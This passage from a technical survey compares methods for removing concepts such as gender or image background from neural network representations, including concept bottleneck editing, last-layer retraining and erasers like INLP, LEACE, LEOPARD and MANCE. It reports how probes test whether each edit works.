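Refitting the readout on the original training pictures repaired some of the damage, but it also made the readout rely on the background again. One post-hoc model's top concepts originally included "beach" and "sea" for waterbirds and "forest" and "tree" for landbirds. After removal and retraining, they included "water" and "bamboo" instead. As in the two-concept example, the refitted readout used the remaining concepts in place of those removed.

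The remedy that Enouen and Galhotra propose, CBDebug, changes the training pictures so that the background no longer predicts the label. The removed concepts are useful here because their scores show, at least roughly, which pictures have which background. The method works as follows:

1. *Label.* Record the scores of the removed concepts for every training picture.
2. *Reweight.* Make a second copy of the data in which the class labels are shuffled at random, so that scores and labels are unrelated. Train a classifier to estimate the probability η that a given pair of scores and label came from the shuffled copy, and give the picture a weight of η / (1 − η).
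3. *Augment.* Take pictures with low weights, which are the ones that fit the bias, and mix in an image of a removed concept. A waterbird over water might get a faint overlay of bamboo while keeping its label.

The researchers then train the readout on the weighted and altered pictures (for PIP-Net, the whole network).

The Waterbirds training set has 1,057 waterbirds over water and 56 over land, and 184 landbirds over water and 3,498 over land. If bird and background were unrelated, about 825 of the waterbirds would be over land. If the scores identified the background perfectly, each of the 56 images of waterbirds over land would get a weight of 825/56, or nearly 15, and each image of a waterbird over water would get a weight of 0.27. Using the background would not help a readout trained with these weights.

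On the post-hoc model, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 25.8% to 51.9%, and reweighting without augmentation reached 55.6%. The standard deviations are about 16 and 15 points, so the results don't show which version is better, and a single run might gain very little or far more than the average. Some instability is to be expected when 56 pictures carry as much total weight as 825. Enouen and Galhotra warn that results with the post-hoc model depend heavily on initialisation. PIP-Net gained less, from 71.9% to 79.4%, but more consistently. With GPT-3.5-turbo choosing the concepts, the full method raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

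The large gains on the post-hoc model all came from new training on data with a weaker correlation, not from zeroing alone. The editor's main contribution was identifying which correlation to weaken.

### Leakage in concept scores

An editor can see "bamboo" in the readout and remove it too. Leakage, where a score carries information unrelated to its name, is harder to deal with.

How a model learns its concept scores affects how much they leak. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) compared three training procedures. In independent training, the readout learns from people's labels for the concepts. In sequential training, the network first learns to predict the concepts, and the readout then learns from those predictions. In joint training, the network and the readout learn together, so the network can adjust its concept scores to suit the final task.

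Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested all three training procedures on knee X-rays that doctors had graded for arthritis. They reduced the bottleneck to a single concept and compared each model with an "oracle" that received the concept's true value. The oracle's typical error in predicting the grade was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept, while jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. Because the jointly trained models predicted the grade better than the true concept value did, their concept scores must have contained other information. Joint training encourages this because including any information that helps predict the grade reduces the network's loss. The other two procedures gave errors much closer to the oracle's, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the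 only procedure that works as intended.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) then found leakage in sequential training as well. The task was to predict whether a handwritten digit is odd or even from only the scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5", with all 4s and 5s removed from the data. The true answer to both questions was therefore always no, so a readout given the true answers could do no better than chance. A readout given the scores was right 69% of the time. The concept network had learned to place every digit on the "no" side of its boundaries, but at different distances from them. Those distances followed the main direction in which the pictures vary, and position along that direction is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

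One response is to round each score to yes or no. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) ran a similar digit experiment in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, where graded scores gave 67.3% accuracy and rounded scores gave 50.5%, which is chance. They attribute leakage entirely to graded scores. Mahinpei and colleagues are less optimistic because they found that a modest number of yes-or-no concepts can also reveal a good deal about a picture, even when the concepts are random and meaningless. Both findings can be true, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of rounded scores, from four with two scores to about a billion with thirty.

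Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty about a concept. In an artificial dataset where that uncertainty indicated the class, rounding reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 51.9%. Lockhart and colleagues raised it to 95.2% by running the network many times with random parts switched off and averaging the rounded answers.

### How much gender leaks

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), Debole, Passerini and colleagues measure leakage by how much better a model's concept scores predict the task label than the true concept values do. They rank the concepts by how closely their true values correlate with the label and start with the least correlated. They train one linear classifier to predict the label from that concept's true value and another to predict it from the model's score. They then add the other concepts one at a time, in order, and repeat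 the comparison after each addition. The leakage measure is the average advantage of the scores over the true values, with negative differences counted as zero. Its maximum is 1.

One task was to predict the gender of people in CelebA from 39 other concepts, such as "bald" and "big lips". This is close to removing gender from the readout and keeping every other concept. A standard bottleneck trained on people's concept labels had a leakage of 0.41, and four models trained on the judgements of vision-language models ranged from 0.42 to 0.99. In every model, the 39 concept scores together predicted gender better than the true values of those concepts did. An editor who relied on the true correlations between concepts would therefore underestimate how much information about gender remained.

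Leakage was lower for identifying 200 species of bird, where the same five kinds of model had values between 0.01 and 0.10. The test relies on linear classifiers, so it can miss information that only a nonlinear readout can extract, and these figures are better read as lower limits.

Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, tested how removing concepts affects a model's decisions. Their model recognises 200 activities, such as frying or pedalling, in photographs of people. It uses 1,976 concepts that a language model suggested, nearly all of them objects and places. The researchers measured bias amplification, which is how much better the predicted activities reveal a person's gender than the true activities do once random errors have made them equally inaccurate. The concept model scored 8.19%,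 hardly better than the 8.68% of a classifier that used the CLIP representation directly.

To find the concepts responsible for bias amplification, the researchers trained the bottleneck to predict gender and examined its largest weights. The concepts with these weights included "a necktie" and "a blouse", but also "clay", "a mat" and "a goal". The researchers also had a language model rate the concepts, and it picked out 46 as the most biased. Removing such concepts and retraining the readout did not reduce bias amplification. Keeping the old readout and zeroing the concepts at test time reduced it by 0.5 percentage points for the 50 concepts from the gender predictor and by 0.3 for the language model's 46, but lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points.

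This matches the theory that refitting undoes part of the effect of zeroing, but the gain from zeroing was small too. Tong and colleagues conclude that all the concepts leak gender to some degree. Bias amplification fell further, to 6.87%, when they trained the readout against an adversary, a second model trained to predict gender from the readout's output. This method requires gender labels for the training pictures, but nobody has to know which concepts carry gender.

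### What a small weight shows

Small weights can together change a model's answer, so an auditor who finds that "gender" already has a small weight may be wrong to decide that no edit is necessary. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, 332 concepts contributed to the score for a picture of someone frying food. The largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove" and "a kitchen", but the 307 smallest added up to about as much as the top eight. When the researchers kept only the top 25, the answer changed from "frying" to "cooking".

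A weight is also hard to interpret without the spread of the score it multiplies. A weight of 0.1 on a score that ranges from 0 to 50 can move the total by 5, while a weight of 2 on a score that ranges from 0 to 1 can move it by only 2. Auditors should compare each concept's contribution to the total, or put all the scores on a common scale first. Even then, the training penalty that drives many weights to exactly zero can make a zero hard to interpret. If "lake" and "water" have nearly identical scores, the penalty may put all the weight on "water", and a zero weight on "lake" would not show whether the model depends on lakes. Large weights can also mislead. In an artificial task where three concepts mattered equally, Mahinpei and colleagues found that leakage made one look more important than it was.

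Attention weights raise the same problem. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each word has its own vector, and an attention weight is the share of one word's vector that goes into the mixture another word receives. Suppose a model screening job applications gives the word "she" an attention weight of 0.01 in its last layer. This shows only that a small share of that word's vector was used directly at that step. The vector could be long enough for even a small share to matter, and earlier layers may have copied the applicant's gender into the vectors of neighbouring words, which have larger weights. Testing whether the model relies on gender requires changing "she" to "he", along with any other words that reveal gender, and checking whether the decision changes.

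### Retraining the last layer

The best results for editing a readout come from a method that doesn't use named concepts. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether a network that relies on the background has failed to learn about birds, or has learned about them but given that information too little weight. They trained networks on Waterbirds and measured worst-group accuracy, which was 73.8% with the usual backgrounds and 93.7% when the same birds were shown on plain grey. When every waterbird in the training set appeared over water and every landbird over land, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. Even with that training set, the network had learned to recognise birds almost as well as one trained only on grey backgrounds, which scored 95.5%.

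They also found that the network's total for a picture is close to the sum of its totals for the bird alone and the background alone. This is nearly the ideal case for editing a readout, because one part can be removed without disturbing the other.

Deep Feature Reweighting keeps the network fixed and fits a new linear readout on a small set of pictures in which every group is equally common, so relying on the background no longer improves the readout's accuracy. This works only if the network has learned the right features. In a harder test, each picture had a simple digit in its top half and a more complex image in its bottom half, and the two were perfectly correlated during training. The original readout misclassified every picture in its worst group of mismatched pictures. A new readout could identify the bottom image when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably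 when it was a photograph of a car or a truck. When the correlation was 99% instead of 100%, the new readout succeeded in all three cases.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reproduced the method on Waterbirds, where it raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 72.9% to 92.6%. They also applied it to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in these photographs have a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones do, so a network can learn that a patch means "benign". The new readout raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%.

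They then looked at which entries of the representation the new readout used. It gave a weight of exactly zero to 65% of them on Waterbirds and 96% on the skin photographs. Some of the zero-weight entries responded to the patch and hardly at all to the lesion. Of the entries it kept, some responded only to the lesion, while others responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. This evidence comes from heat maps of a few example pictures, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate. If the maps are right, retraining the readout can discard an entry that detects only the background, but it has to keep or discard a mixed entry whole, because no choice of weights can separate the entry's two parts.

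### Zeroing compared with leaving the concept out

Last-layer retraining requires pictures with known backgrounds, which an editor may not have. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) report the most favourable result for plain zeroing in *CHOQOLATE*. Their model starts with CLIP concept scores and merges related ones into a few intermediate nodes. Each node is a weighted average of the scores and of the smaller and larger score in every pair, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. To remove a concept, they zero every weight that involves it, including those for pairs, and rescale the rest to add up to 1 again.

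Kazmierczak and colleagues compared zeroing the weights of unwanted concepts with training a model without those concepts. On Waterbirds, where the unwanted concepts concerned the background, worst-group accuracy was 46.5% in the original model, 60.3% in the model trained without them and 68.3% after zeroing. On CelebA, where they concerned gender, the figures were 23.9%, 32.2% and 37.8%. The results after zeroing vary by 10 to 12 points between runs, so the researchers claim only that zeroing does as well as leaving the concepts out.

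Even a tie is informative, because one might expect a model that never had the concept to show less of the unwanted pattern. They suggest that the extra concepts improve training and that removing them afterwards suppresses the pattern. Omitted-variable bias is a simpler explanation, since a model trained without "lake" is more likely to rely on proxies for it. The proof applies to a weighted sum and not to their more complicated nodes, but the result is in the direction it predicts.

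Rescaling may also explain why zeroing worked here and failed in Enouen and Galhotra's post-hoc model. Kazmierczak and colleagues always rescale, and rescaling accounted for most of the gain in the experiment with ten scenarios. An easy test would be to add a rescaling step to the edits that failed.

On the same Waterbirds task, last-layer retraining reached only 53.2% in the 2026 comparison, below the 92.6% that Le and colleagues reported. The starting models were very different, since Le and colleagues retrained the readout of a network that had been trained on the bird pictures. The 2026 result therefore doesn't show that zeroing beats retraining in general, and the edited model still misclassified almost a third of its worst group.

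### What accuracy by group can show

Nearly all of these experiments use worst-group accuracy to evaluate an edit, which is a practical measure of how often the model fails where it used to fail most. For measuring dependence on the background, it is less reliable than the difference in accuracy between pictures with the same label and different backgrounds, which can be calculated from the same data. The Waterbirds pictures are composites, so a difference in accuracy between waterbirds over water and waterbirds over land is probably due to the background. The following gaps, in percentage points, come from the accuracies that Le and colleagues report before and after they retrained the readout.

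| Comparison | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, over water and over land | 23.7 | 2.5 |
| Landbirds, over land and over water | 13.1 | 4.2 |
| Malignant lesions, with and without a patch | 0.6 | 12.8 |
| Benign lesions, with and without a patch | 5.7 | 18.1 |

On Waterbirds the new readout came close to output independence. On the skin photographs the gaps grew, although worst-group accuracy rose by more than 20 points. Much of that rise looks like a change of threshold. Among lesions without a patch, accuracy rose for malignant ones and fell from 94.3% to 77.7% for benign ones, as would happen if the model classified more lesions as malignant. No malignant lesion in the collection had a patch, so the researchers pasted patches onto some of them. The new readout may have learned to recognise the pasting, which could explain the wider gap for malignant lesions.

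These experiments don't show that a capability has been removed, because zeroing a concept's weight and retraining the last layer both leave the representation unchanged. Le and colleagues found their patch detectors by looking at entries whose new weight was zero, and those entries still responded to patches. Anyone who can fit a new readout can use them again.

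## Experiments that search erased representations for the concept

Unlike zeroing, erasure is meant to prevent even a new readout from recovering the concept. To test this, researchers train a new probe on the erased representations and compare its accuracy with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the more common value. Erasers from 2016 to 2022 typically blocked the kind of probe they were designed to block, but a different kind could still recover the concept. With erasers from 2025 and 2026, several kinds of probe score close to the baseline, although more sensitive tests still find traces of the concept in some data.

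### Subtracting gender from word vectors

Early work on erasure dealt with word vectors, lists of numbers that represent single words. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, so the vectors pick up social patterns in the text they are learned from. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took the differences between the vectors for paired words such as "she" and "he" and found the main direction they share. They then removed that direction from the vectors for words such as "nurse", whose definitions do not mention gender.

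Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that subtracting a gender direction from word embeddings hides the bias without removing it. Words that had leaned towards one gender before the edit still clustered together. "Nurse" may have lost its link to "she", but it is still close to other words that used to lean female. Subtracting one direction leaves every other feature correlated with gender in place, just as zeroing one concept's weight leaves its proxies in place.

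In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) labelled GloVe word vectors as male-biased or female-biased. Before any edit, a linear classifier recovered the label more than 99% of the time. After linear erasure of one direction, that classifier was right 54% of the time, but a neural network with a single hidden layer was right 97% of the time.

They also ran an association test that Gonen and Goldberg had used, which measures whether men's first names are closer than women's to the names of scientific fields, as opposed to artistic ones. The association score fell from 1.56 to 0.74, and the remaining association was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right, because subtraction roughly halved the association but left gender almost fully recoverable.

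### Training against an adversary

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested a method for removing the concept during training. An adversary tries to predict a demographic attribute of a text's author from the text's representation, while the main network learns to do its own task and make the adversary fail. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the main network and trained a new classifier on its representations, and this classifier recovered the attribute.

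An adversary can fail even when the representation still contains the information it is looking for. Suppose the adversary has learned that a positive number in some entry means a female author. The main network can make it wrong by reversing the sign of that entry, then reverse the sign again once the adversary has adapted. The adversary may be wrong half the time or more throughout training, yet a new probe trained on the finished representations will be right every time.

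Researchers now routinely train a new probe after erasure, and later adversarial methods have not done well on this test either. Akbari and colleagues compared several earlier erasers, including an adversarial one from 2021, on versions of BERT fine-tuned for a task. On three datasets, a nonlinear probe still scored 12 to 14 points above the majority baseline after even the best of these erasers was applied.

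### Iterative nullspace projection

If one subtraction leaves other directions that predict the concept, an obvious remedy is to keep subtracting. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) do this in *Null It Out*, with a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. *Fit.* Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representations.
2. *Project.* Subtract from every representation the part that lies along the classifier's weights. This classifier now gives every input the same score.
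3. *Repeat.* Train a new classifier on what remains, and stop when it does no better than the majority baseline.

In the earlier example with two concept scores, INLP deletes the entire representation. The score c₁ equals the background, and c₂, the score for webbed feet, agrees with the background in 80% of pictures. The first classifier uses only c₁, so INLP deletes c₁. The second classifier uses c₂ and is right 80% of the time, so INLP deletes c₂ too. LEACE makes the same representation linearly guarded by removing only one direction, and it keeps c₂ − 0.6c₁.

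INLP also protects only against linear probes. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) used it to erase gender, safety and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) from the representations of 13 language models. For each of the 39 combinations of model and concept, they chose a second property that the erasure should preserve, such as profession for gender. They used the INLP step that erased the most without lowering accuracy on the second property by more than one point. On average, a nonlinear probe still beat the baseline by 14.1 points after INLP and by 18.3 points after LEACE.

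### Why the number of directions depends on the coordinates

INLP removes one direction per round, but a concept that takes 40 rounds to erase is not necessarily spread over 40 dimensions of the representation. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of rounds can change even when the information does not.

In the two-concept example, INLP needs two rounds. Suppose the network instead stores c₁ and d, where d = c₂ − 0.6c₁. This is the same information, since adding 0.6c₁ to d recovers c₂. The first classifier again uses only c₁, and INLP deletes c₁. But d has the same average over both backgrounds, so training gives the second classifier a weight of zero and INLP stops after one round. The result changes because INLP always subtracts at right angles to the classifier's boundary, and which directions are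 at right angles depends on the coordinates.

Jin and colleagues prove a version of this for a normally distributed concept mixed with an unrelated quantity. Erasure takes one round if the coordinates keep the two apart and two rounds if they mix them at all, although removing one direction would be enough in both cases. In an eight-dimensional example, a concept that needs only two directions took two rounds in some coordinates and eight in others, and the eight rounds removed the entire representation. Rotating the coordinates does not change the number of rounds, but stretching or shearing them does. The number also becomes stable if the eraser measures angles after whitening the data, as LEACE does, but Jin and colleagues point out that this is still a choice of geometry and does not reveal the concept's true size.

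The effect also appears in a trained network. Jin and colleagues took representations from V-JEPA 2, a video model, and erased information about whether a hand was touching an object. They then repeated the erasure in five stretched versions of the same coordinates. After ten rounds, a newly trained probe ranked a random picture showing contact above a random picture without it in 66.5% of pairs in the original coordinates and an average of 77.6% in the stretched ones.

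### Erasing in a kernel's space

A nonlinear eraser can use the linear method if it first adds entries to the representation. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two vectors are, and using one is equivalent to comparing the vectors after adding new entries computed from the old ones. For a common polynomial kernel, the new entries include the product of every pair of old entries. In the exclusive-or pattern, the product x₁x₂ encodes the background. Since this product is now an entry, an eraser can subtract it like any other direction.

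*Kernelized Concept Erasure* uses this idea on the GloVe vectors. A classifier learns to predict gender from the extended vectors, while the eraser learns which single direction to delete to make the classifier least accurate. A neural network then converts the result back into a vector of the original length.

The protection depended on the probe using the same kernel as the eraser. When it did, its average accuracy in predicting gender ranged from 49% to 75% across kernels, with 59% for polynomial kernels. A polynomial probe with slightly different settings was right 98% of the time. The neural network with one hidden layer was right 97% of the time whichever kernel the eraser had used, and combining several kernels did not help.

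Akbari and colleagues convincingly explain that subtracting a direction from the extended vectors produces only linear guardedness in the extended space. A probe that applies further nonlinear functions to those vectors can still find the concept, just as an ordinary nonlinear probe can after LEACE.

### Four nonlinear erasers tested on biographies

Most of the recent methods are tested on Bias in Bios, a dataset that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built from short biographies on the web. Each biography is labelled with one of 28 professions and a gender, male or female. The version that *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* uses has 399,423 biographies. About 54% are of men and about 30% are of professors, so always guessing "male" is right about 54% of the time, and always guessing "professor" about 30%. With BERT's representations, a nonlinear probe recovers gender 99.4% of the time and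 profession 80.0% of the time. A good eraser would lower the accuracy for gender to about 54% and leave the accuracy for profession unchanged.

LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, searches for a projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions and makes the two groups' distributions match. It compares the similarity of representations within each group to their similarity across groups, using a kernel for which the two are equal only if the distributions are identical. The better version of LEOPARD first removes the linear signal with LEACE. Because LEOPARD can only drop whole directions, it loses a lot of information when the concept is in a combination of entries. In the exclusive-or pattern, it must drop either x₁ or x₂ to remove their product.

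**Obliviator**, from Akbari and colleagues, can transform a representation nonlinearly as well as project it. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Ordinary covariance compares the entries of a representation with the concept, while HSIC also compares smooth functions of those entries and sums the squared covariances. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent. Obliviator alternates between two steps. It first trains an encoder to reduce the HSIC between the encoder's output and the concept while keeping the HSIC between that output and the original representation high. It then selects the functions of the output that covary most with the original representation and not at all with the concept, and uses them as the input for the next round. If task labels such as profession are available, both steps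 can use them to decide what to keep.

**MANCE** starts from the observation that real inputs produce only a small part of all possible vectors. An edit that moves a representation out of that region may damage information that nobody meant to touch. In each round the method does the following:

1. It uses a nonlinear probe to work out which small change to each representation would most affect the probe's prediction.
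2. It finds the nearest unedited representations and keeps only the part of the change that lies along the main directions in which those neighbours differ.
3. It reduces the representation along the resulting direction, by no more than a fixed fraction of the distance to the neighbours.

A new probe replaces the old one every eight rounds. The full version, MANCE++, begins with LEACE and a correction for the largest differences in how the two groups vary.

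Avitan and colleagues compared the methods on their 39 combinations of model and concept, again allowing a one-point loss on the second property. Obliviator left a nonlinear probe 4.3 points above the baseline on average. MANCE++ could stay within the limit in 33 cases, where it left the probe an average of 1.6 points above the baseline. Without the restriction to neighbouring directions, the average rose to 5.7 points and only 20 cases stayed within the limit. Gender was harder to remove than the other concepts. When profession accuracy could fall by at most one point, MANCE++ brought the probe to within half a point of the baseline for 3 of the 13 models. When it could fall by up to five points, MANCE++ reached that level for 12 models and Obliviator for none.

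These results probably overstate somewhat how well MANCE++ performs. Avitan and colleagues chose the best step of each erasure using the same 2,400 test examples on which they report the results. Accuracy measured on that many examples varies by about a point by chance, and picking the step closest to the baseline favours steps where chance helped. The comparison with Obliviator is also uncertain, because the paper reports in one place that Obliviator stayed within the one-point limit in all 39 cases and in another that it did so in only 13.

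**The encoder-decoder method** of Simai and colleagues, from October 2026, has the simplest objective of the four. The erased representation consists of 512 numbers. The decoder receives the person's gender separately, so these numbers don't need to include it. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between the 512 numbers and gender, and uses no profession labels.

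The table compares the methods on BERT's representations of the biographies. FaRM (2022) and KRaM (2023) are earlier nonlinear erasers that spread out the representations within each group.

| Representation | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.4% | 80.0% | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
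| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
| Obliviator | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Encoder-decoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

The majority baseline for gender was 53.5% in the first set of measurements and 53.7% in the second. The two sets used different probes, so small differences between their results mean little, but the encoder-decoder method's lead in profession accuracy is too large to dismiss for that reason.

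Simai and colleagues also tested their erased biographies with three other kinds of probe. A neural network of a different depth recovered gender 55.6% of the time, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel 54.3%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each biography the most common gender among the biographies most similar to it, 56.8%. These results are 0.6 to 3.1 points above the baseline. The same kinds of probe recovered profession between 73.3% and 75.4% of the time. In 2022, switching to another kind of probe had restored nearly all of the accuracy.

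### What erasure costs

Earlier methods that fully erased gender from the biographies lowered profession accuracy by about a third. The encoder-decoder method lowers it by about six points, so most of the earlier loss came from the methods and was avoidable. Some loss is probably unavoidable because gender and profession are correlated. Kernel erasure lowered profession accuracy only from 76.9% to 74.2%, but this is not a reason to prefer it, because other probes easily recovered gender from the word vectors.

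Removing the last traces of a concept tends to cause the greatest loss of other information. When Simai and colleagues trained their eraser for 200 passes through the data, a probe recovered gender 60.4% of the time and profession 76.3% of the time. After 500 passes, it recovered gender 54.7% of the time and profession 72.3%. The trade-off is steeper with LEOPARD, where going from 150 dimensions to 50 lowers gender accuracy by less than two points and profession accuracy by more than eleven.

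How much profession information is lost when gender is erased also depends on the model that produced the representations. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator preserved more of this information in representations from the larger models Llama and DeepSeek than in those from BERT. With DeepSeek and profession labels, it removed gender with only a mild loss. They conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and need not reflect a real link between gender and work. This seems right for much of the loss, but accuracy is a coarse measure, because a classifier can still pick the right profession when the representation has lost much of its detail about the person.

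High accuracy on a second task also doesn't show that the original network can still use an erased representation. A new classifier can learn to use the representation in whatever form it takes, but the network's later layers cannot. Obliviator's output may not even have the right number of entries for those layers. The encoder-decoder method can rebuild a representation of the right length, and Simai and colleagues fed such representations into the last step of the language model Qwen2.5-7B while it wrote text. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the unmodified model, rose from 3.4 to 2,807. It rose similarly when they rebuilt the representations without changing any concept, so the cause was small rebuilding errors. With a code of 2,048 numbers and more training data, perplexity fell to 10.9.

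### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

A probe can miss information that a simpler probe of a different kind finds. Simai and colleagues also erased race from BERT's representations of tweets, using a dataset that infers race from whether the tweet is in African-American or Standard American English. In one version of the task, where the baseline was 50.1%, a neural network recovered the label 52.9% of the time, which on its own would suggest nearly complete erasure. A much simpler nearest-neighbour probe recovered it 57.3% of the time.

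Results can differ even between two neural-network probes. In the table above, gender accuracy after KRaM is 2.9 points above the baseline. Akbari and colleagues tested KRaM on BERT representations of the biographies and found that neither it nor any other earlier method came within about 8 points of the baseline. They tried several nonlinear probes and reported the highest accuracy. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* used a software library's standard neural network, which has one hidden layer of 100 units by default. The two teams may also have trained KRaM differently, but the stronger probes used by Akbari and colleagues probably explain much of the gap.

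*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reports description length as well as probe accuracy. Description length measures how hard the concept is for a probe to learn, so a higher figure means better erasure. FaRM scores 236.9 and LEOPARD with 50 dimensions scores 193.5, so gender is harder to learn from FaRM's representations, even though the probe predicts gender more accurately from them.

An eraser fitted to too little data can leave the concept detectable. Jin and colleagues generated artificial representations with 1,024 entries, only one of which determined the label, and used a sample to estimate which direction to remove. When the sample had 100 examples, a fresh probe still ranked a positive example above a negative one in 88.1% of pairs, compared with 57.2% when it had 8,000. They also point out that a linear probe trained on the same examples used to fit the eraser must fail, so erasure would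 have looked perfect in such a test even with 100 examples.

In addition to using probes, Simai and colleagues tested directly whether the erased tweets were independent of the race label. They computed HSIC between the two, then shuffled the labels 500 times to see how large HSIC would be by chance. They did this on 20 separate samples of each size. If the erasure were perfect, about one sample in 20 would appear dependent by accident. For the task with the 50.1% baseline, none of the samples of 1,000 tweets appeared dependent, but 4 of the samples of 2,000 did, as did 13 of the samples of 5,000. The erased tweets therefore still depend on race, but so weakly that it takes thousands of examples to detect. They do not report this test for the biographies, where the same may well be true. HSIC had nevertheless fallen to less than a sixtieth of its original value, so the erasure was substantial.

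Finally, a probe may fail because its training does not find a solution that exists. Simai and colleagues studied another kind of edit, which shifts and rescales a model's representations of toxic text to resemble those of harmless text. A new probe identified toxic prompts 71.3% of the time from the edited representations, compared with 86.8% from unedited ones. When the researchers reversed the edit and trained the probe again, accuracy rose to 84.9%. Reversing the edit with a known formula adds no information, so all the information the second probe used was already in the edited representations.

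These problems all make erasure look better than it is. A probe that clearly beats the baseline on new examples shows that the concept is still there. Failed probes become more convincing evidence of erasure as people try more kinds of probe, but they never prove full guardedness.

### Why a successful probe does not prove use

A successful probe may have detected something other than the concept it is named after. In one of the photograph collections that Jin and colleagues used, the label records whether a hand is touching something. That label can be predicted almost perfectly from whether the photograph's annotations include an object box. A probe could therefore do well by detecting objects, without any information about touch. An eraser trained on the same labels might likewise remove information about objects rather than touch.

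Even when a probe finds the concept, its accuracy may be a poor guide to how a system uses it. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, all seven kinds of eraser reduced the association between names and fields in word vectors by about the same amount, to scores between 0.71 and 0.75, but a neural network could still recover gender 97% of the time after each one. A program that compares words by the similarity of their vectors would still show much less of the old association, while one that fed the same vectors into its own neural network could learn to use gender again.

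## Concepts that are correlated with the task

Suppose a set of biographies contains only nurses and professors, and most of the nurses are women. Removing gender from the representations could then mean two things. It could mean that they contain no information about gender, which requires hiding much of the difference between nurses and professors, because anyone who can tell the professions apart can guess gender better than chance. Or it could mean that they contain no information about gender beyond what can be inferred from profession. Profession can then stay, but women and men in the same profession must look alike. One edit could meet both requirements if gender and profession were unrelated, but when they are correlated, no edit that keeps any information about profession can meet both, as He and colleagues prove for labels and concepts with two values.

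### Probes that learn the task as well

Many erasers find a concept by training a probe, and a probe for gender may also learn profession. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when gender is perfectly readable from the representation. They assume that some entries of the representation respond only to the concept and the others only to the task, and that the concept entries separate the concept's two values without error. Their probe maximizes its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples. If the task entries match the concept among those examples, giving them some weight widens the margin, so the probe uses them even though they don't make it more accurate.

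An invented example has one entry for gender, g, and one for profession, p.

| Person | g | p | g after removal | p after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Man, professor | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, professor | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Man, nurse | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The sign of g identifies everyone's gender, with a margin of 1. The probe weights g and p equally because this widens the margin to about 1.41. INLP repeatedly subtracts the part of a representation that lies along a probe's weights, and its first round here replaces p with (p − g)/2. A classifier that predicted profession from p alone, and so ignored gender, now depends on gender. It can no longer classify the female nurse or the male professor. A second round of INLP would delete everything left in the representation.

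To test this on trained networks, Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers that did not use the concept, which they obtained by training only on examples with one value of it. Correctly removing the concept would therefore have changed nothing. One classifier detected number words in artificial sentences, with sentence length as the concept. Another judged whether one sentence contradicts another, with the presence of words such as "never" as the concept. Two more worked on tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept. The researchers then ran INLP on data in which the concept and the task label agreed in anywhere from 50% of examples (no correlation) to nearly all of them.

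Accuracy on the artificial sentences fell to chance (50%) at every level of correlation, and it fell faster when the correlation was higher. The contradiction classifier also ended at chance except when there was no correlation, and the tweet classifiers ended below 60%. Stopping when task accuracy started to drop did not solve the problem. With 80% agreement in the artificial sentences, accuracy started to drop after about seven rounds. At that point, changing only the length of a sentence shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

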